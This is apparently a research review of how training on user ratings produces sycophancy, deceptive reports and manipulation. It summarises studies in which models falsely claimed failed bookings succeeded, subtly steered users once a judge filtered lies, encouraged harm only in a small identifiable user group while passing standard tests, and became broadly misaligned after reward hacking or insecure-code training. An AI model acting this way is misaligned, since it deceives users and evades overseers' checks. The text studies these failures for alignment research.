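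The main weakness is that no group got a neutral adviser. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user had done. The results therefore compare approval with condemnation, and some of the preference for the flattering version may be dislike of an unfairly harsh chatbot. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because, when they tried one, people often took its replies as approval. They also did not establish who was at fault in the live conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Finally, the study recorded whether participants said they would use the adviser again, but did not track whether they did.

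There is similar evidence from real users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

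People who seek validation may simply be generous with their ratings, so the higher rate does not prove that the risky replies caused it. The team also tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between responses. This one was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but on invented prompts it too sometimes preferred the response with the greater risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to people's interests, but they allow that many people really do want to defer to someone else.

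### How training amplifies a mild preference

A preference of half a point on a seven-point scale sounds harmless. But the earlier calculation of the effect of one update showed that a small, constant difference in reward can multiply the odds of flattery several times over. That calculation assumed one flattering answer and one plain one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend it to models that can agree or disagree in many different ways. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

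Suppose that a user states something false and that the starting model agrees with a share p of the time. As before, training weights each response by exp(reward/β), where β is the price of moving away from the reference model. Let A be the average of this weight over the agreeing responses, C its average over the correcting ones, and Z its average over all responses. The change in the share of agreement is then

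p(1 − p)(A − C)/Z.

Agreement increases exactly when A is greater than C. With gentle training, this means that agreeing responses earn a higher reward on average. As training gets stronger, the exponential gives more weight to the highest-rewarded responses, which can reverse the direction of the change in agreement.

In an invented example, a model initially agrees with users 20% of the time and corrects them otherwise. Every correction gets a reward of 0.5. Of the agreeing responses, 90% are clumsy and get 0.4, and 10% are charming and get 0.9. Agreement therefore averages 0.45, less than correction, and gentle training with β = 1 reduces it slightly, to 19.4%. Stronger training with β = 0.1 and the same rewards raises it to 59%, although a developer who checked only the average rewards would expect it to fall.

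The same thing happens when a developer leaves the weights unchanged and uses a reward model to pick the best of several replies. With the rewards above, choosing the better of two replies cuts agreement from 20% to about 7%, because the charming kind makes up only 2% of replies and so seldom appears in a pair. Choosing the best of 16 raises agreement to 28%, and choosing the best of 64 raises it to 73%.

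The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, and close to zero when it almost never agrees. Training therefore does little to amplify sycophancy on questions where the model reliably states the facts whatever the user believes.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is inherent in any training on people's choices between two answers. On this account, raters have complex reasons for preferring an answer, and a single choice loses most of them but still captures agreement, which is a simple surface feature. Collecting more ratings therefore cannot remove the bias. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) reaches a similar result by modelling a learner that can represent honesty and agreement only as opposite ends of one scale. More ratings from people who share a bias will only measure that bias more precisely, but this does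 not show that all preference training makes sycophancy worse. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, that depends on whether the reward favours agreement on the given prompts. They found that it did on a substantial share of the prompts they tested, though not all, and that such gaps in reward changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

### Ratings before consequences

Even a rater who doesn't enjoy flattery can misjudge how things will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect in a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the prices and features of three products, while the customer has to ask the chatbot about them. The customer's true benefit is −1 for buying something that lacks the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price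 of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on the preferences of simulated customers who judged the conversation before finding out what they had bought. Satisfaction rose steadily during training, while true benefit fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The researchers call this a positive illusion. An optimistic falsehood raises the rating because customers are rating what they expect to get.

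A chatbot trained in a similar way had the same effect on real people playing the customer. They rated its service 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the conversation, but 2.65 after they learned whether the product met their needs. Their average benefit was −0.16. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%.

Many errors stay hidden, and a rater who cannot find the error in a persuasive wrong answer rewards it as much as a right one. Wen and colleagues (2024) studied paid raters who judged answers to factual and programming questions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that Wen's team found that training on such judgements can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers are correct.

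### Changing the rater instead of the answer

A system can also earn better ratings if its behaviour changes what people want, or which people stay to give ratings. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its audience more predictable. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. They stress that such a change can be desirable, as when a collision warning leads a driver to brake and prevents the predicted crash.

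Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to change users hidden if it exists but does not affect what a system learns. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click is not rewarded for making users easier to predict next month. The researchers' experiments show that changing the training method can make a hidden incentive affect what the system learns, even if the measure of success stays the same.

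In one experiment, a simple program played a game in which its score depended on its current and previous moves. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to learn only from its current score, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with duplicates of the highest-scoring fifth. Copies that cooperated had usually also cooperated in the previous round, so they scored well and were duplicated. With large groups of copies, cooperation often took over, even though each copy was still learning only from its current score.

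Krueger and colleagues then applied the same selection to a toy news recommender. In this simulation, readers grow more interested in any topic they are shown and use the service less if it bores them. Selection among 20 recommenders improved the predictions faster and changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers built both effects on readers into the simulation, so the experiment shows how selection exploits such effects, but not how strong they are in real readers. Rotating the copies among separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well in the recommender.

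Some companies train several versions of a chatbot and release the one with the best usage figures. If one version happens to make users more dependent, it would do better in a comparison based on return visits, even if every version learned only from reactions to single replies. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's reported use of daily return visits in choosing the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, though nothing published shows that dependence explained that version's success.

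### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would produce feedback gaming in a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, whose ratings came from another language model. They treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down, then trained the model on them with KTO. Each round used the newly trained version, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

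They built four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
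| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because the method can only reinforce replies that the model already produces by chance, and safety training had made the harmful ones rare. The behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion weights.

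In the booking setting, the software returned an error that the user could not see. If the model reported the error, the user tended to give the model a low rating. Besides falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, the model sometimes acted as if it had not yet tried to book and asked the user for more details. Users gave their ratings before travelling, when they might not yet know that the booking had failed.

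### Two users in a hundred

Most real people would not approve of a therapist who recommended drugs, so the researchers changed the therapy setting to have only some users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. Background notes portrayed the users who rewarded harm as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harm, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else properly. According to the paper, the exact cue that distinguishes the two groups does not matter, and the result holds even if the notes never call anyone gullible.

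Such a small group can have this effect because the best response to each prompt depends only on the reward for that prompt. In the earlier example, flattery started at 5%, and a reward advantage of 0.1 with β = 0.05 raised it to 28%. Suppose the model can recognise the 2% of users who give flattery this advantage, and everyone else rates flattery 0.1 lower than a plain answer. At the optimum, flattery rises to 28% for the small group and falls to 0.7% for the others. The overall rate drops from 5% to about 1.3%, so a developer looking only at the average would conclude that training had made the model more honest. If the model could not tell the groups apart, the majority's ratings would push flattery below 1% for everyone.

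A smaller group supplies fewer examples, so in practice the model may take longer to learn to tell it apart from the majority. But the majority's good judgement does not protect the minority once something in the prompt identifies them. Williams and colleagues point out that using paid raters is safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A chatbot that keeps notes on its users has much more of this information.

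Standard tests largely missed these changes, since harmful behaviour that depends on a cue will not appear in a test that lacks the cue. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the scores often did not change even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm. The model trained with 2% of such users scored no differently from the original.

### Safety data and filters

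Williams and colleagues tried two common safeguards. They first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased. The sycophancy and toxicity scores did improve, so the safeguard made the model look safer than it was. General safety examples may have had little effect on the few situations in which users' ratings still rewarded harm.

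The other safeguard used the language model GPT-4o-mini as a judge to identify harmful conversations and remove them from the training data. The researchers tried giving the judge a simple instruction, a written set of principles, and a harm scale from one to five with a strict cut-off. They also tried a version that kept the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

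In the booking setting, filtering made the deception subtler. The judge caught false claims of success, so the model stopped making them and learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users never found out about the error, so they had no reason to complain. The judge often failed to recognise this steering as harmful, and it also missed much of the manipulation in the risky-advice setting.

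In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to be harmful from borderline cases the judge had passed. One likely reason is that, as with Cursor's invalid tool calls, the harmful examples were discarded, so training could not penalise the behaviour in them. The milder examples left in the data still teach the model that encouragement is rewarded, without showing it where to stop.

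### How much simulated users can show

The researchers decided what would please their simulated users, so the experiments show how a chatbot changes when ratings reward harmful behaviour, but not how common such ratings are. The risky-advice setting is the most artificial because users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly, which the paper calls unrealistic.

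Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, and that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users sometimes reward harm. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found related effects with real people in lower-stakes tasks. Williams and colleagues expect ordinary users to be easier to game than the raters in that work, who were strangers to the model, because a model can learn more about ordinary users.

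The argument about a small minority of users is convincing evidence that targeting is possible. But the simulated minority was unusually easy to learn from, because its members all rewarded the same behaviour and had background notes that set them apart, while real ratings are sparse and inconsistent. Wen and colleagues' result concerns raters who misjudged whether an answer was correct, so it supports the claim that training can reward misleading people, but gives less support to the claim that a model would seek out vulnerable users and encourage them to harm themselves.

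Real products also combine user ratings with other rewards. Meta trained its chatbot this way, and the most visible effect of rewarding heart reactions was that the chatbot said goodbye too often, which is far milder than anything in the simulations. But Han and colleagues' results would not have revealed harm confined to a small group of users.

### Would longer-term satisfaction be a better target?

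If the problem is that people rate too soon, one remedy is to ask them later. Liang and colleagues tested a version of this called hindsight simulation. After the simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution. The customer then rates the service with that knowledge. This simulation does not use the chatbot's sales talk, so nothing the chatbot tells the customer can improve the simulated outcome or exploit the simulation's mistakes.

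The study with real people compared this chatbot with the one trained on immediate ratings. About half of the 200 participants used each version.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally. The 0.05 difference is well within chance for groups of this size. An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have given a company no reason to choose the honest version, even though it was far better for the company's customers.

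Other researchers argue that rewarding a system for long-term results makes manipulation more attractive, because influence takes time to produce rewards. In Krueger and colleagues' game, cooperating lowers a player's reward in the current round but raises the total over two rounds. When the researchers replaced their selection method with one that added up rewards over a set number of rounds, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one. A chatbot could similarly accept a slightly worse rating today to make a user easier to please for months.

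*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes this concern precise. It compares how a person's preferences develop when they use the system with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. A goal creates an incentive for influence if every best way of pursuing it changes that development. This definition doesn't separate harmful influence from the kind a good teacher has on a pupil. It does show why asking people later whether they are satisfied may not help, because if the system has changed what they want, their answers will reflect the new preferences.

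The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Liang and colleagues gave the rater more information, but still trained the chatbot on single short encounters with customers whose needs stayed fixed. The argument against long horizons concerns systems that collect rewards over many encounters, during which people can change. A company could therefore adopt the hindsight method without rewarding its chatbot for a user's satisfaction over several months.

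Rewarding a system for return visits extends the period over which it can benefit from its influence on users, but return visits don't measure whether its advice was good. In the Science experiments, a single flattering conversation made people say they were more likely to come back, so a reward based on return visits could favour flattery, just as one based on thumbs-up ratings does.

Ratings given after a user has acted on advice can also fail when the outcome misleads the user. In Williams and colleagues' risky-advice setting, the simulated user gave feedback after trying the harmful thing and enjoying it but before the damage appeared, so the rating rewarded the manipulation. A user may also never see what would have happened with different advice. Someone whom a chatbot persuades not to apologise after a quarrel may lose a friend and conclude that the friend was unreasonable, without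 learning what an apology would have achieved.

The prediction that longer horizons will make language models more manipulative still lacks direct experimental support. Williams and colleagues trained models over as many as ten steps of conversation and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with training over one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect harmful behaviour to increase as methods improve, which is plausible but untested. The shop experiment gives developers some reason to base delayed feedback on facts rather than users' feelings. For example, a chatbot can persuade a traveller to be content with a booking, but this doesn't affect whether the airline has a record of it.

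## Why does a habit learned in one setting appear in others?

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes only with the 2% of simulated users who rewarded this. But training can also spread a habit from the kind of conversation where it was rewarded to others where it wasn't, as happened when OpenAI's models began to mention goblins.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

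After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI searched for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, and the increases did not look alarming at the time.

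The habit grew with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that it clustered among users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses ((66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5)).

The playful prompt explains some of this. To find what else contributed, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare training responses with and without creature words on the same tasks. The reward for sounding Nerdy scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. A reward with no preference would have done so in about half. The figure counts datasets, so it does not measure how strong the preference was.

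OpenAI applied this reward only in conversations with the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common in those conversations during training, they also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Both rates can grow this way and still differ 78-fold. For example, if goblins go from one in 100 responses to three in 100 with the Nerdy prompt, and from one in 7,800 to three in 7,800 in the rest of ChatGPT, both rates have tripled and the gap is unchanged.

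The habit came from a reward for matching a chosen personality, and OpenAI's account does not mention user ratings. The mechanism still applies to training on user interactions, because a training step uses only the number attached to a response, regardless of where that number came from. User signals can also be concentrated in a few settings, as Meta's hearts were. But a company that collects ratings in every setting may also hear from people who dislike the habit, if they rate the responses that show it.

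### Why a reward in one place changes behaviour in another

A reward applied only in Nerdy conversations can also change a model's behaviour in other conversations, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt. The earlier formula for the best response to a reward does not capture this effect because it treats every prompt separately.

A crude model shows how the spread depends on the training data. Let the log-odds of a creature word (the logarithm of its odds) be a in ordinary conversations and a + b when the Nerdy prompt is present. Rewarding a creature word such as "goblin" in a Nerdy conversation raises a and b by the same amount, because both contribute equally to the log-odds. If training raises the Nerdy log-odds by 2, a and b each rise by 1. The odds of a creature word then increase by a factor of e² (about 7.4) in Nerdy conversations and e (about 2.7) in ordinary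 ones, although the training included no ordinary conversations.

Suppose the developer adds ordinary conversations in which mentioning goblins lowers the reward. These reduce a but don't change b, so training can end with a back where it started and b higher by 2. The model then uses the word more often only in Nerdy conversations. In this account, the near-equal proportional rise that OpenAI measured corresponds to a change almost entirely in a.

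The connection between two behaviours can be much less obvious than a shared word. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed or trained to love a particular animal such as elephants, acted as the judge and scored each list. The lists could not contain the animals' names, but the writer's own preference could still shift towards the judge's animal, compared with a paired run whose judge preferred a different one. This happens because some lists depend on the same weights as the preference for that animal, so training the writer to produce those lists more often also strengthens the preference.

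Kim and Choi found this effect in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. Judges from a different model family produced no detectable transfer, so the result gives little reason to expect human ratings to pass on hidden traits in this way. The effect matters more to a company that uses one version of a model to score another.

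A useful habit can also spread until it does damage. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to write small software tools. Early in training, tools with helper functions passed more tests, so the model wrote more of them. By the sixth training step, its helper structures were so elaborate that a tool's declared name sometimes matched none of its functions. The overall reward did not reliably reveal this fault, and only a separate count of mismatched names showed it.

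### When outputs become training data

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with both words. The investigators also found an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

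OpenAI attributes the habit's persistence to a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded responses mention goblins, and those responses then serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Training a model on its own outputs can make a word more common if the sample over-represents the setting where the habit is strongest. With a fair sample, the model should go on using the word about as often as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of Nerdy responses and 0.04% of ordinary ones mention a goblin, and that a tenth of the reused examples come from Nerdy. The word then appears in 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.04% = 0.336% of the examples, more than eight times the ordinary rate. If the developer has also removed the Nerdy prompt, nothing in the examples links the word to that personality. Choosing the highest-scoring outputs for reuse would add to the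 effect, because the reward gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins.

The loop is a plausible cause of the increase, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it contributed, because the company has not said how much of GPT-5.5's data came from earlier outputs or compared the model with a version trained without them. A company that fine-tunes on the replies its users liked runs a similar loop.

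For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to a standing instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the words without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction.

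### From insecure code to murder advice

Training on one narrow task can also make a model behave badly in unrelated ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered without comment with code that contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, according to a language model acting as judge. In one case, it suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

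Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% with the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Training on secure code did not cause it, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The researchers infer that the model learns from the intent the examples imply as well as from the code. The model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so the effect also differs from a loss of refusals.

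Later studies confirm the effect but report very different sizes for it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice and saw misaligned answers rise from 0% to 40.7%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a test in which nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Both the subject of the bad examples and the model affect the rate. Most of the datasets are at least partly synthetic, and Betley and colleagues accept that their questions may not predict harm in practice.

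An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025, which Kaplan summarises, is closer to the way products learn because the misbehaviour began with reward hacking, and the researchers did not have to write thousands of bad examples. Their model learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding environments, then behaved badly on six other evaluations, including sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

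Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that many kinds of bad behaviour depend on a common internal feature, which Wang's team called a "toxic persona", and that training on any one of these behaviours strengthens the feature. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow training weakens the alignment a model already had, and Kaplan adopts this view. Betley and colleagues found the effect even in a model with no alignment training, which is hard to explain by weakened alignment alone. However, they had to put their questions inside a programming task, where insecure code and hostile answers are difficult to tell apart.

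In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn one narrow task equally well with less of the broad effect. They found no strong example of this. They also report that training shifted the model's internal activity similarly on the training prompts and on unrelated questions.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

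Even training data without harmful content can make a model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests. The share of replies with the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

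Both models are now old, but newer small models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca in two ways. One adjusted all the weights, and the other used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

| | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
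|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, all weights trained | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| General knowledge score, all weights trained | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| General knowledge score, LoRA | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

The run that produced the 75.4% figure also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 14 points, and after 5,000 examples the model was close to guessing on a test with four options per question. A developer would notice such damage. The LoRA result is more worrying for a product, because 5,000 harmless examples raised compliance to 44.8% and lowered the knowledge score by only about three points. The same training raised compliance in Qwen2.5-7B only from 7.3% to 9.1%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on maths problems also weakened refusals, though less than harmful data did.

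The loss is often easy to repair. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring harmful compliance down to 0% after the 100-example run, and 50 after the 5,000-example run. They conclude that the model still detects harmful requests, but that detecting them no longer triggers a refusal. Qi and colleagues had less success mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data. Even with 1,000 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful compliance was 22.1%. The two teams used different models, and Guo's team repaired its model after the harmless training had finished. In a product that retrains continually, the next batch of harmless data could undo the repair.

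Training on harmless examples can either increase or decrease a model's compliance with harmful requests. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, compared 357 small models, nearly all of them fine-tuned on translations of the same 1,000 harmless examples into one of nine languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance in English generally fell after training in another language. A developer who tested only in English could therefore miss the problem or even conclude that the model had become safer.

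All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on prepared answers, and reinforcement learning on user reactions may affect refusals differently. Rewarding heart reactions from users raised safety violations only slightly in Meta's chatbot, whose training also included a safety reward.

### When a habit stays where it was learned

Two experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that a behaviour stays confined when the model can distinguish the cases where training favours it from those where it doesn't. In the first, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful answers and 100 refusals, and it gave the worst kind of answer to 23% of harmful requests. In the second, they added three nonsense words to the 100 training requests that were paired with harmful answers. The rate fell to 4.2% on harmful requests without the three words but was 63.3% on requests with them. Betley's team found a similar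 result in its original paper, *Emergent Misalignment*. Models trained to write insecure code only after a trigger were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

The chatbot that targeted 2% of its simulated users learned under the same conditions, and its cue was the users' background notes. In the crude model above, the majority's ratings keep *a* low while the minority's ratings raise *b*. ChatGPT's training also had a clear cue, the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI describes no penalty for mentioning goblins in other conversations.

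A habit is therefore more likely to stay confined to one setting when the prompt identifies that setting and training rewards something different elsewhere. If this is right, training on user ratings should teach a model to behave differently towards identifiable groups of users who want opposite things. Habits that most users don't care enough about to rate should spread. None of these studies varied the two conditions separately, so the prediction rests on comparisons between different models and tasks.

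A habit can also seem confined to one setting because the test looks too little like the training. When Betley and colleagues asked their open questions in a format that resembled code, misaligned answers became more common, even in models that had seemed unaffected. Kaplan found a similar effect with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers. He trained versions of the model on medical advice with different shares of subtly harmful examples. With reasoning on, versions trained on up to 75% harmful advice answered much like one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, their answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so users could encounter a change in behaviour that tests with the default setting had missed.

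## Whose preferences are lost when a system learns from feedback?

When the prompt shows which kind of user is asking, a model can learn to give each kind the answers they prefer. Often the prompt doesn't show this, and the model has to learn a single way of answering people who want different things. Some users have less influence on what it learns because they rate fewer replies, disagree with a larger group, or have already stopped using the system.

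### Who presses the button

Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's users rate one reply in 100 and the other 10% rate one in 300. If everyone gets the same number of replies, then out of 100,000 replies the larger group rates 900 and the smaller group 33. The smaller group makes up 10% of the users but supplies only 3.6% of the ratings.

Nobody outside the companies knows how realistic these rates are, and no company appears to have published rating rates by language, dialect or country. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes user research on feedback mechanisms as scarce. One exception it cites is a 2025 analysis by Cooper and Zafiroglu, which found that ChatGPT's interface encourages quick, frequent comments on performance and discourages users from discussing replies with one another. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down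 button in Claude are a self-selected group, and may do so mostly when a reply is notably good or bad.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, gives an indirect hint about who volunteers an opinion. Of the people who finished the survey, 81.4% used chatbots daily, compared with 28.7% of those who gave up partway. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly, but only 20 of those who gave up had rated it, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Clicking thumbs up or down takes far less effort than finishing a long survey, so the imbalance may be smaller among people who rate replies.

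People also rate differently depending on what they are doing. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict ratings well by recognising the type of request, without judging the reply. Users also tended to ignore clarifying questions and rate the concrete answer that followed, so the reward model came to favour long answers over questions. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on the predicted ratings and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

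Written follow-ups are skewed too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that negative feedback was frequent in the later turns of a conversation and positive feedback was rare. A company that learned from follow-ups instead of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would hear mostly complaints, and mostly from people who were still talking to the chatbot after several turns.

If speakers of one language gave a thumbs-down more freely than other users, a reward model could learn to score replies in that language lower, whatever their quality. A popular but unconfirmed story is that ChatGPT stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users had downvoted so many of its replies. *Lost in Translation*, by the translation company Ciklopea, repeats the story without a source.

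Paid raters aren't a neutral alternative. One reason Han and colleagues give for training on user reactions is that expert annotators' judgements often differ from what users want. Even research designed to include more kinds of people has large gaps. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) uses PRISM, a collection of people's stated preferences and ratings of chatbots, and notes that the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, with only one African country represented. The French government has tried to fill one gap with a website that collects French-language prompts and users' votes between two models' replies. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper on that project, says that some voters may not read both replies and that a model may win votes just by answering faster.

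### One reward for people who disagree

More ratings from the smaller group would help only up to a point, because a single reward still has to combine the views of people who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity.

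They imagine a company whose chatbot helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

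Suppose that 20% of customers are poor and gain 10 units of benefit from being told about the grant, while the other 80% lose 1 unit from having to read about it. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of raters prefer the reply without it, so a standard reward model would score that reply higher by log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. If the chatbot initially mentions the grant half the time, training with the usual KL penalty and β = 0.5 cuts this to about 6%. With the β of 0.05 used in earlier examples, the optimum is to mention the grant in about one reply in a trillion.

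The benefit to poor students disappears because a comparison records which reply a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, however many there are. They also prove that a standard reward model, given enough data and with every pair of replies compared equally often, instead ranks replies by the share of raters who prefer each one to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns points according to its place on each ballot.

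The Borda count can choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose 55% of users want long answers and 45% want short ones, and both groups rank medium-length answers second and medium-length answers full of jokes third. On average, a long answer then beats the alternatives 55% of the time, a short one 45% and a plain medium one 67%, so the plain medium answer wins. If the developer removes the joke-filled answer from the comparison, the plain medium answer's average falls to 50% and the long answer wins, even though no user's preferences have changed and the joke-filled answer could not have won. The outcome can therefore depend on which replies the model generated for comparison.

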